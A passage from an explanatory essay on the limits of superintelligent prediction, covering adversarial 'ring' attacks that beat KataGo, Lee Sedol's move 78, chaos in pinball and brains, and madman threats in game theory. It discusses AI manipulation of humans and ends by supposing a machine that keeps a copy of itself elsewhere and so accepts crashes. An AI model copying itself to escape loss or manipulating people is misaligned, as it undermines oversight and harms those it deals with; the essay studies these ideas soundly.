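| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. In the "gift" attack, it needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would have to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

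In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo soon beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. The next attacker then changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to answer, but KataGo's training on one version didn't carry over well to the next. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the researchers could cover.

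The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing power they required, especially against deep search. They also made the programs harder for people to beat. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows Pelrine beating the December 2023 network in March 2024, but with its search turned off.

Those results are now more than two years old. KataGo's volunteers have kept training, and in April 2026 they announced a large and "very strong" new network. Nobody seems to have published a test of it against a newly trained attacker, so it is unknown whether the newest networks still lose to rings. Good results against the old attackers would do little to settle this, because the 2023 and 2024 networks also did well against them.

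In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading professional, started with two extra stones and beat KataGo two games to one, apparently without any trick of this kind. Pelrine, an amateur, had used the ring to beat an earlier version of KataGo even though the program started with nine extra stones.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professional players, made the most famous surprising move against a Go program in March 2016. He had lost the first three games of a five-game match to AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, and was behind in the fourth. At move 78, he placed a stone in a narrow gap between Black's stones in the centre. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000.

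AlphaGo replied badly at move 79. Its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% and didn't fall sharply until move 87. AlphaGo then played several plainly bad moves and resigned at move 180. Lee lost the fifth game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

The low estimate may have hurt AlphaGo before move 78, because its search spent little time on moves that its network considered unlikely. It probably reached the position without having examined Lee's move properly. Once Lee had played it, AlphaGo no longer had to predict the move and had time to search from the actual position, but it still misjudged the position for another eight moves.

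An unlikely move isn't enough by itself. In the second game AlphaGo played move 37, which it also gave about a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen by a human player, and it won that game because the move was good. Lee didn't choose move 78 at random. He said afterwards that it was the only move he could see. Someone picking at random among the roughly 284 empty points would have been about 35 times as likely to choose it as AlphaGo's estimate for a human player, but would have lost the game long before then.

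At the time, the Chinese professional Gu Li called it a divine move. Later analysis found replies that would have kept AlphaGo ahead. When Lee retired in 2019, he said the move should not have worked and attributed his win to a bug in the program. The move was therefore closer to a very good trap than to a perfect move, because it depended on a mistake by AlphaGo, as the ring depends on a mistake by KataGo. Lee, however, found his move during the game, without millions of practice positions.

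### Would a superintelligence have such gaps?

A sceptic can fairly say that KataGo is a poor model of a superintelligence. It only plays Go, and the copies in these matches could not learn from losing. A person who had lost one large ring of stones would watch for the next, and a machine with general intelligence presumably would too. On this view, the matches showed that a narrow program lacked common sense, which a superintelligence would have by definition.

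Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) replies that many people also expected image-recognition programs to stop making absurd mistakes once they became capable enough. KataGo is far better than any human on average, but it still has gaps. The article adds that a DeepMind team had independently found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and concludes that this whole method of training is vulnerable.

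The Go results show that a machine much stronger than us on average can still have a weakness we can exploit. They are much weaker evidence about machines that work differently. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods like those behind the best poker programs, which aim to limit the worst possible loss, and defences that change during an attack.

The sceptic's evidence is also limited. A perfect strategy for Go exists, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no computer can check them all, and any real player must rely on estimates that could be wrong somewhere. These errors could, however, become harder to find. The original attacker reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 positions after about 1,200 days of computing on a standard graphics chip. Another 1,155 days of training against the repaired KataGo got it to only 47%. If that trend continued, the errors might remain but take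 too much computing for a weaker side to find.

A person facing a superintelligence would probably not get a million practice games against a copy of it that never learned, but practice against a similar machine might be enough. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, without having trained against it. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, using what he had learned from KataGo's defeats.

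## Pinball and how far ahead any predictor can see

KataGo lost because it misjudged positions that it could see completely. A predictor with perfect judgement would still have to measure the world before forecasting it. In a chaotic system, even a tiny measurement error keeps multiplying and soon ruins the forecast. This can happen even when the system follows simple laws that leave nothing to chance.

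*You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) shows how quickly this happens. Jeffrey Heninger wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence. His simplified pinball table has no slope or friction, and only three round disks matter. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, with a 5 cm gap between any two. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

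### Twelve bounces

Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. If R is the disk's radius, those directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, which doubles the difference, so the two balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, they are at least

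L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ.

Heninger starts with an error the size of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre. The error grows fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it is about 244 million times larger, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball is heading for the centre of a disk, the other will miss it.

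| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| A millionth of the width of an atom | 21 |

Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. A machine that measures a million times more accurately than its rival can predict only eight or nine bounces further. Greater intelligence might help it build a better camera, but it wouldn't help with the forecast itself, which needs only school geometry.

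Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out anything better than atomic precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly would make its speed less certain. That seems too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, if quantum uncertainty were the only limit, a predictor could forecast a little over 20 bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second. Those bounces would take only about a second, and in practice heat and tiny flaws in the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner.

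### A ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some tasks leave a superintelligence little room to outperform humans. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no predictor, however intelligent, can forecast a long series of bounces. Their main example from nature is the weather. They say that after about ten days, a simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

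In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson list the arguments they think chaos affects. They begin with a kind of story in which a machine says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this "ridiculous", because chaos would break the chain somewhere. Even without chaos, a plan with 50 steps that each go as planned 90% of the time would work only about once in 200 attempts.

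The two authors admit that few people's fears depend on that story. They think chaos matters most for two other ideas, the room for improvement above human ability and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. If brains amplify atomic-scale disturbances, the copy will soon behave differently from the original. A machine then couldn't find the sentence that would persuade you by trying thousands of them on a copy of you. It would also struggle to threaten you with simulated copies that can't tell whether they are you. Acausal trade, in which two agents cooperate without contact because each can predict the other, would be harder too. The same objection applies to Aaronson's view that a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem must contain a copy of the player.

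Heninger and Johnson present the list as a starting point for discussion. They also reject Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's stronger claim that people helped by narrow AI programs could compete with a superintelligence because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts replies that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence still gives some advantage when there is chaos.

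### How professionals play pinball

Heninger also describes how professionals play real pinball. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, avoiding the parts of the table where it bounces chaotically. He calls the result "a pretty boring game", but it gets high scores. Those scores undermine his conclusion that nobody can plan to do consistently well without predicting the ball. A professional needs to predict only one shot at a time, because catching the ball removes the errors from the previous shot.

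Heninger proved that nobody can forecast a long series of bounces, but critics of the pinball argument replied that the score depends on whether the player can play in a way that doesn't require one. They added that someone who wanted a high score could also open the machine and change the scoreboard.

Plans that don't depend on a forecast are common outside games. A farmer can't know in March whether it will rain in the second week of July, but if she builds a reservoir, she will have water either way. Her ignorance costs her money, since she wouldn't need the reservoir in a year that she knew would be wet. But the cost is limited, and she can control it without a better forecast. A chess engine is in an even better position, because it doesn't need to forecast its opponent's moves at all.

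*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies to arguments of this kind that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, humans shouldn't be able to plan much either. Someone who accepts that humans plan successfully but expects little more from a superintelligence must believe that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. According to the paper, there is no good reason to believe this, particularly as most people expect human science to keep advancing. The paper doesn't show how many regularities remain, though, and the number probably differs greatly between, say, medicine and long-range weather forecasting.

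### Correcting the ball as it moves

The 12-bounce limit applies to someone who makes a forecast and then only watches. Suppose a player can see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. By the next disk, the error has typically grown to about half a millimetre. The player measures again and nudges the ball back towards the intended path, so the error never builds up, and a hundred bounces require no more precision than ten. Without corrections, a hundred bounces would multiply the starting error by 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰.

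Chaos can even make a system easier to steer. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that uses the many repeating patterns within a chaotic system, each of which the system could follow forever if undisturbed. These patterns are unstable, so the system never stays in one for long, but sooner or later it passes close to each of them. Someone who wants a particular pattern can wait until the system comes near it, then use small pushes to keep the system there.

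Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with an equation that biologists use as a simple model of animal populations:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Here xₙ is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r measures how fast the animals breed. When r is 3.8, the population rises and falls chaotically. But if xₙ were ever exactly 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.7368, it would stay there.

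Near that level, any error grows by a factor of about 1.8 each year and changes sign. If the population is 0.005 too high and nobody intervenes, it will be about 0.009 too low next year and off by 0.10 by the fifth year.

A keeper who can slightly alter the breeding rate, perhaps by changing the food supply, can prevent this. Raising r by a small amount Δr raises next year's population by about

0.7368 × (1 − 0.7368) × Δr = 0.194Δr.

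To cancel the expected error, this must equal 1.8 × 0.005, so Δr is about 0.046. The keeper raises r from 3.8 to 3.846, a change of 1.2%, and next year's error is only 0.0002. After that, even smaller changes are enough.

The keeper may have to wait a long time for the population to come close enough to the target. In a one-variable system like this one, halving the largest permitted push roughly doubles the average wait. Random disturbances may also knock the population away from the target, and the keeper then has to wait again.

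William Ditto and colleagues first tested the method in a laboratory in 1990, on a thin metal ribbon ten centimetres long. The ribbon's stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it, and in a varying field the ribbon bends back and forth chaotically. By adjusting the field slightly, they made the ribbon repeat the same movement more than 200,000 times over about 64 hours. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, the adjustments never exceeded 9%. The team had no exact theory of the ribbon and worked out the adjustments by watching how it moved.

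Small pushes can also send a chaotic system somewhere new. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a NASA probe that made the first visit to a comet in 1985. The probe had little fuel left after years in space, but the combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon made its path chaotic, so small changes of course had large effects later. On its last pass it flew very close to the Moon, which flung it towards the comet.

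These methods work only if the controller can observe the system, influence it, and act before the errors grow too large. A laboratory ribbon meets all three conditions, but a hurricane doesn't with present technology. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their efforts every day. An opponent, unlike a ribbon, can also act against the controller.

### When the odds are still predictable

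A predictor can know how likely each outcome of a chaotic system is without knowing which one will happen. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London a year from today, but weather records show how often it rains there at that time of year. *How chaotic is chaos?*, a blog post about scientific machine learning, explains that even a very accurate model of a chaotic system soon departs from the system's actual path. The path it predicts still looks realistic, though, and the model describes the system's general behaviour well.

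A predictor often needs to know only the odds, although knowing them was no help against Uniform-bot. An insurer that knows how often storms occur can make a profit without forecasting any of them. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably, so past frequencies are a poor guide.

### Whether human choices are chaotic

For chaos to make people unpredictable, disturbances in the brain must grow large and fast enough to change what someone decides. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence, which is strongest for small groups of nerve cells. In one group of connected cells from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. For the whole brain, the clearest evidence comes from epileptic seizures, during which the uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether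 normal brain activity is chaotic. Electrodes on the scalp record millions of cells at once, and chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in such recordings.

The same nerve cells can be regular in one situation and chaotic in another. When researchers flashed a light fewer than nine times a second, the retinas of humans and salamanders gave the same response to every flash. Above nine flashes a second, the responses alternated between two forms. Above 12, the pattern repeated every four flashes, and above 15 it became chaotic.

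AI Impacts concludes that parts of the brain become unpredictable in less than a second, even to someone who knows their state as well as possible. The rate of error growth in the guinea pig cells fits this conclusion. An initial error of one part in a million must double about 20 times to become as large as the quantity being measured, which takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at that rate. At the rate seen in seizures, it takes 6 to 10 seconds, so a predictor could see several seconds ahead if it could measure a whole living brain that precisely, which nobody can do at present.

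It is much less clear that these disturbances affect decisions. Taro Toyoizumi, a neuroscientist quoted by the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024), says that experimenters have disturbed a single neuron and watched the effect spread to others, but that whether the brain is chaotic is "still a debate". In artificial networks, according to The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, a small input sets off every cell if the connections are too strong, and even a large input dies out if they are too weak. Many researchers suspect that the brain stays near the boundary between the two, where some disturbances would spread widely and others would disappear.

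Even if a disturbance spreads, it may have no effect on behaviour. Electrical noise disturbs the parts of a computer chip, but the chip still adds correctly because its designers built each part to work despite small fluctuations. Heninger and Johnson don't think the brain has a level that always blocks disturbances, but they accept that it is hard to show that a disturbance can pass through every level from atoms to behaviour.

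Averaging can also get a reliable answer from an unreliable set of cells. Toyoizumi and a colleague built a chaotic model of a brain network that had to locate an object. One cell fired if the object was to the north, another if it was north-east, and so on. The wrong cell might fire at any moment, but each cell's firing rate over time still carried information about the object's location.

Maxwell Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days, while they talked, slept and used their phones or computers. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted their behaviour. When they changed what they were doing, the networks moved chaotically through many configurations in bursts of rapid activity. This suggests that a person is harder to predict while switching activities than while continuing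 one, but it doesn't show that a microscopic disturbance determines which activity comes next.

Most choices are easy to predict because one option is much more attractive than the others. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, and disturbances in her brain shift that preference each morning by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If she likes both equally, she chooses tea half the time. If she prefers coffee by one standard deviation of the random shifts, she chooses tea 16% of the time, and if she prefers it by three, about once in 740 mornings. With a preference that strong, a predictor that knows her tastes but nothing about her neurons will rarely be wrong about which drink she chooses, though it may be unable to predict when she will lift the cup.

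For the same reason, a persuader doesn't need a copy of someone's brain. A good salesman can't predict the exact words of a customer's next objection, but he can adjust his pitch once he hears it, much as Ditto's team adjusted the magnetic field. Chaos would make it harder to plan a whole conversation in advance, and any influence might fade once the conversation stopped. AI Impacts suggests the upper limit on manipulation may be fairly low, but says it hasn't yet checked this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved.

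Unpredictability can help a hunted animal. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* describes how moths that hear a bat approaching first fly directly away from it. As the bat gets closer, the neurons that control their flight fire more and more erratically, and the moths tumble through the air.

A person playing matching pennies is in a similar position, with no reason to prefer heads or tails, so disturbances in the brain should matter more here than in almost any other choice. Yet Aaronson's simple program guessed most of his students' key presses, so whatever chaos there is in the brain didn't hide their habits. A die is harder to predict because small differences in the throw grow with each bounce. A predictor with a fast camera might know the result shortly before the die stops, but to know it before the throw, it would have to foresee the movement of the player's hand very precisely.

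## Threats and promises from a player who may not act in his own interest

Someone playing matching pennies loses money when his opponent predicts his moves. A player can win other contests because his opponent correctly predicts that he would do something disastrous for both of them if the opponent didn't back down. An example is a shopkeeper who would burn down his shop rather than pay a protection racket. Game theorists study such contests with the game of Chicken.

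You and another driver speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each of you can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but a crash is far worse. In the table, your result comes first in each pair.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| You go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability q, you average −q by swerving and

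(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q

by going straight. These are equal when q is 1/10, so you should swerve if you think there is more than a 10% chance that the other driver won't.

A driver who has welded his steering wheel in place can't swerve. If you see the weld, you know you will lose 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, so you swerve and he wins. The result is the same if he could swerve but would rather die than lose face. Even an 11% chance that he is mad is enough to make you swerve, so a sane driver can gain if you mistake him for a mad one.

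In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver playing chicken who gets into his car drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window, puts on very dark glasses, and finally throws out the steering wheel. Kahn added that this driver has a problem if his opponent isn't watching, or has done the same thing. Two drivers without steering wheels crash and lose 10 each. Suppose a fraction m of drivers commit themselves this way, and each gains 1 when the other driver gives way. If all the uncommitted drivers give way, a committed driver averages 1 − 11m, so he loses on average when more than one driver in 11 is committed.

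Readers of Yudkowsky's *Lawful Uncertainty* disagreed about whether Chicken rewards randomness. One said a player should be random to avoid being predictable, and another said the best strategy is to convince the opponent that you are crazy. They had different versions of the game in mind. If the drivers meet once and can't communicate, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy is random. Each goes straight one time in ten, they crash in one game in 100, and each averages −0.1. If a driver can first show a sane opponent that he is committed to going straight, he gets 1.

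### Making a disastrous threat believable

Merely announcing that you will go straight achieves little, because a sensible opponent knows that you would rather swerve at the last moment than crash. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being rational, or seeming to be, isn't always an advantage in a conflict. People can't easily threaten someone who doesn't seem to understand the consequences, and they have reason to believe his threats.

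The strategist Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the same problem in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the RAND Corporation's reprint of the lecture, describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a blackmailer can accept the result or punish the victim. Punishment usually hurts the blackmailer too, so the victim may not believe the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more plausible, all of which work in Chicken.

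The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, like the driver with the welded wheel. He can also put up a forfeit, such as a bet that he loses if he swerves. If the bet is worth more than 9, he would rather crash, since he would then lose more than 10 by swerving. He can make the victim unsure which choice is rational for the blackmailer, for example by hinting that his car has armour. Finally, he can appear irrational or, like Hitler in Ellsberg's example, actually be irrational. Ellsberg gave another lecture that month called "The Political Uses of Madness".

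Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump on purpose, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

For example, suppose you want a concession that would gain you 10 and lose your opponent 5. The only thing you can threaten is a disaster in which each of you would lose 100, and nobody believes you would choose that. But you may be able to take a step that has a 6% chance of causing the disaster. An opponent who refuses would then lose 6 on average, so it is better to concede and lose 5. The threat is also easier to believe, because you would lose an average of 6 by carrying it out instead of 100. Randomness helps because the opponent knows the odds, but neither of you knows whether the disaster will happen.

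### Nixon's signals in 1969

Richard Nixon became US president in January 1969 and hoped to end the Vietnam War on favourable terms within the year. Burr and Kimball (2015) reconstructed his plans from declassified files and trace his approach to Dwight Eisenhower, whose vice-president he had been. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War. In 1965, a State Department official looked for evidence of this warning and found only vaguer signals.

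Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later explained that the strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. In the spring of 1969 the navy practised laying mines, so that North Vietnam would expect it to mine the port of Haiphong. In July Nixon warned through a French intermediary that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" unless the peace talks had succeeded by 1 November. His staff planned a campaign of bombing and mining, and a September draft included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railway lines.

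Nixon called off the campaign in October. He was worried about how it would look alongside the large anti-war demonstrations due that autumn, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had argued that a similar military plan would not be decisive. Instead, he ordered a secret nuclear alert, which lasted from 13 to 30 October. It involved bombers, missile submarines and warships in several seas, according to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002). Near the end, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over eastern Alaska. Nixon apparently hoped the alert would worry the Soviet Union enough that it would press North Vietnam to compromise.

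The signal was deliberately mild. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the bomber command, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), called for actions that the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening. The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but in late October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern, and North Vietnam did not give way. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon thought, or may not have noticed the alert.

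The alert may not have been about Vietnam. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians found no definitive explanation despite having full access to the classified files. Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. General Earle Wheeler, the most senior American officer, wrote afterwards that he couldn't easily judge the operation's success because he didn't know its objectives.

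*The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) concluded that the operation was ineffective and dangerous. One danger came from a nuclear war exercise already planned for the same month. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets might intercept a practice order to use nuclear weapons and connect it with the real movements of American forces. Laird agreed to limit the exercise to officials in the Washington area. The president also didn't fully control his signal. According to the paper, officials and commanders resisted some orders, carried out others only in part, and carried out still others more vigorously when it suited them.

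The episode is a weak test of whether madness works, because Nixon did not behave much like a madman. His deadline passed without the attack he had threatened. Anyone who predicted he would act like an ordinary, cautious president would have been right.

### Whether a reputation for madness helps leaders

A single case can't settle the question, so the political scientist Roseanne McManus looked for a pattern across many leaders. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019), the first large statistical test of the theory, she used news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed to others. She then examined their success in general deterrence, which means discouraging other states from starting a dispute, and in crisis bargaining, which means getting your way once a dispute has begun.

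She found that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence. In crisis bargaining it is sometimes harmful too, but it may help under certain conditions. According to a Tufts University overview of her work, one condition is that the reputation is slight.

McManus (2019) argued in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that the kind of madness also matters. According to the Tufts overview, the strategy can help leaders who seem to have extreme aims, but not those known for extreme tactics. It also works better for leaders who seem mad about one situation than for those who seem mad by nature.

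Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found more support for the madman theory than most earlier researchers had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages over foreign opponents, but it hurt him significantly at home, which could cancel those advantages. A foreign government has less to fear from a mad leader if it expects his own public to restrain him.

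McManus studied real disputes, but leaders who seem mad may differ from other leaders in ways that also affect how often they get into disputes and how those disputes end. In a survey experiment, the researcher can vary how mad the leader seems and keep everything else the same, but respondents have nothing at stake in an imaginary crisis.

McManus (2025), in a talk also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, explained that a strong reputation for irrationality can backfire because it makes a leader's threats more believable but his promises less so. Schelling had pointed out that every threat contains a promise. A gunman who says he will shoot if you take another step also has to convince you that he won't shoot if you stop.

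For example, a leader demands a province worth 3 to you, and you would lose 20 in a war. The table shows your average loss if you refuse and if you hand over the province.

| How the leader seems | Chance of war if you refuse | Chance of war if you give way | Average loss if you refuse | Average loss if you give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| Mad about this province | 40% | 5% | 8 | 4 |
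| Mad about everything | 90% | 85% | 18 | 20 |

Giving way makes sense only against the leader who is mad about this province. It saves you 20 times the amount by which it lowers the chance of war, so it is worth losing the province only if that chance falls by more than 15 percentage points. The leader who is mad about everything is by far the most likely to attack, but giving way to him hardly changes the risk. His neighbours might as well arm themselves, or even attack first, because leaving him alone doesn't bring peace. This fits McManus's finding about general deterrence.

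### A promise with hidden odds

Hidden randomness weakens promises in the same way. In the lending game that Kovařík and colleagues analysed, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob earn $20,000 each, and if it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Alice won't lend if she can't examine the robot, because Bob always does at least as well with one that defects.

Suppose that Alice can pay 2 to learn exactly what the robot will do. At best, she would always pay and the robot would always cooperate, leaving her with 18 and Bob with 20. This isn't stable, because if the robot always cooperated, Alice would trust it without paying, and Bob would then be tempted to send a thief.

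In the stable outcome, both take some risks. A cooperative robot earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice examines it. A thief earns him 100 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she examines it, so the two robots are equally good for him when she trusts blindly 20% of the time. Trusting blindly saves Alice 2 but loses her 100 if the robot is a thief, so her two choices are equally good when Bob sends a thief 2% of the time. She then averages 17.6 and he averages 20, so both do far better than if she walked away.

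Now suppose that her 2 buys only the odds. Bob's temptation grows in steps:

1. He plans to send a robot that always cooperates, which would earn him 20.
2. He considers one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it, since she would average 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8. Bob would average 20.8.
3. Each further percentage point of defection gains him another 0.8. At 85% cooperation, Alice averages exactly 2 from the loan, which just covers her fee.
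4. Bob can go lower still, because Alice can't get the fee back once she has paid it. The limit is her break-even point of 100/120, or about 83.3%, where Bob averages 33.3.
5. Alice foresees this and won't pay to look. If she trusted blindly instead, Bob would send a thief, so she walks away.

Bob would have made 20 if he had been unable to hide the draw. He would be better off if he could prove that his robot contained no source of randomness, because Alice could then learn exactly what it would do from its odds.

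### When the odds are enough

Learning the odds can help if Alice has a good alternative to trusting the robot fully. Kovařík and colleagues let her trust it partly, for example by secretly registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. This lowers the profits but makes it harder for the robot to steal from her.

| | The robot cooperates | The robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
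| Alice trusts partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability c, she prefers full trust when

20c − 100(1 − c) > 10c − 25(1 − c),

which means when c is more than 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that level, full trust earns Bob an average of 29.4. If he made the robot any worse, Alice would switch to partial trust and his average would fall to about 11.8. So he stops at 88.2%, where Alice still averages 5.9 from the loan before paying for the analysis.

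Bob still has to send a thief occasionally, or Alice would have no reason to examine the robot. Compared with examining it, partly trusting it unexamined saves her 2 but loses her 25 if it is a thief. In the stable outcome, Bob therefore sends a thief 8% of the time (2/25). Alice examines the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise partly trusts it unexamined. She averages about 3.4 after the fee, and Bob averages about 17.2.

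Both players gain from the analysis, but Alice gets less than a fifth of the 17.6 she would have averaged in the original game if she could learn exactly what the robot would do. The analysis also helps only if the robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partly. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the robot sees Alice's choice before acting, learning the odds can't produce a new outcome that is better for both players.

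They also describe situations in which both sides do better if Alice learns only the odds, because Bob needs some privacy. For example, Bob might happily show a business partner how often his night guard takes each route, but if she could find out tonight's route, he might not let her near the building.

### How a very capable predictor changes these games

A real commitment works best against an opponent who is sure to recognise it. If an ordinary driver notices the missing steering wheel with probability p and otherwise goes straight, the committed driver averages

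p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10,

which is a loss unless p is more than 10/11, or about 91%. A predictor that always recognises a real commitment, and cares about avoiding a crash, swerves every time. Here, better prediction helps the mad driver.

A bluffer does worse. He acts mad but will swerve at the last moment if the other car keeps coming. Suppose that one in five of the drivers who act mad really is mad. An ordinary opponent who can't tell them apart should swerve for all of them, and loses 1 each time. A predictor swerves only for the mad ones and goes straight against the rest, so it averages

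(0.2 × −1) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.6.

In a game of chicken, a superintelligent predictor still loses to drivers who are actually mad, but it beats the much larger number who are pretending. It would have foreseen that Nixon would not act on his deadline.

Threats that leave something to chance also become weaker if the predictor knows the random outcome in advance. In the earlier example, it could safely refuse in the 94% of cases where the risky step would do no harm, and concede only in the other 6%. To keep the threat effective, the threatener would need a source of randomness that the predictor couldn't foresee.

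Promises are different, because an honest person wants the other side to know what he will do. A borrower who will certainly repay can easily get a loan from a lender who foresees this, just as someone who will certainly take one box does well in Newcomb's problem.

The predictor can make commitments too. If it has visibly locked its own steering wheel first, a person who throws his away will only cause a crash. It might also adopt a rule of never swerving for anyone who made himself irrational in order to win. If people knew about the rule and believed it, they would gain nothing by doing this, so the predictor would rarely have to carry out the threat. But it would crash into anyone who did it because he hadn't heard of the rule or didn't believe it.

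Threatening to crash works only if the predictor would lose more by crashing than by swerving. A machine that kept a copy of itself elsewhere might lose only 0.5 in a crash, compared with 1 for swerving. It would drive straight at the madman even though it had predicted him perfectly.
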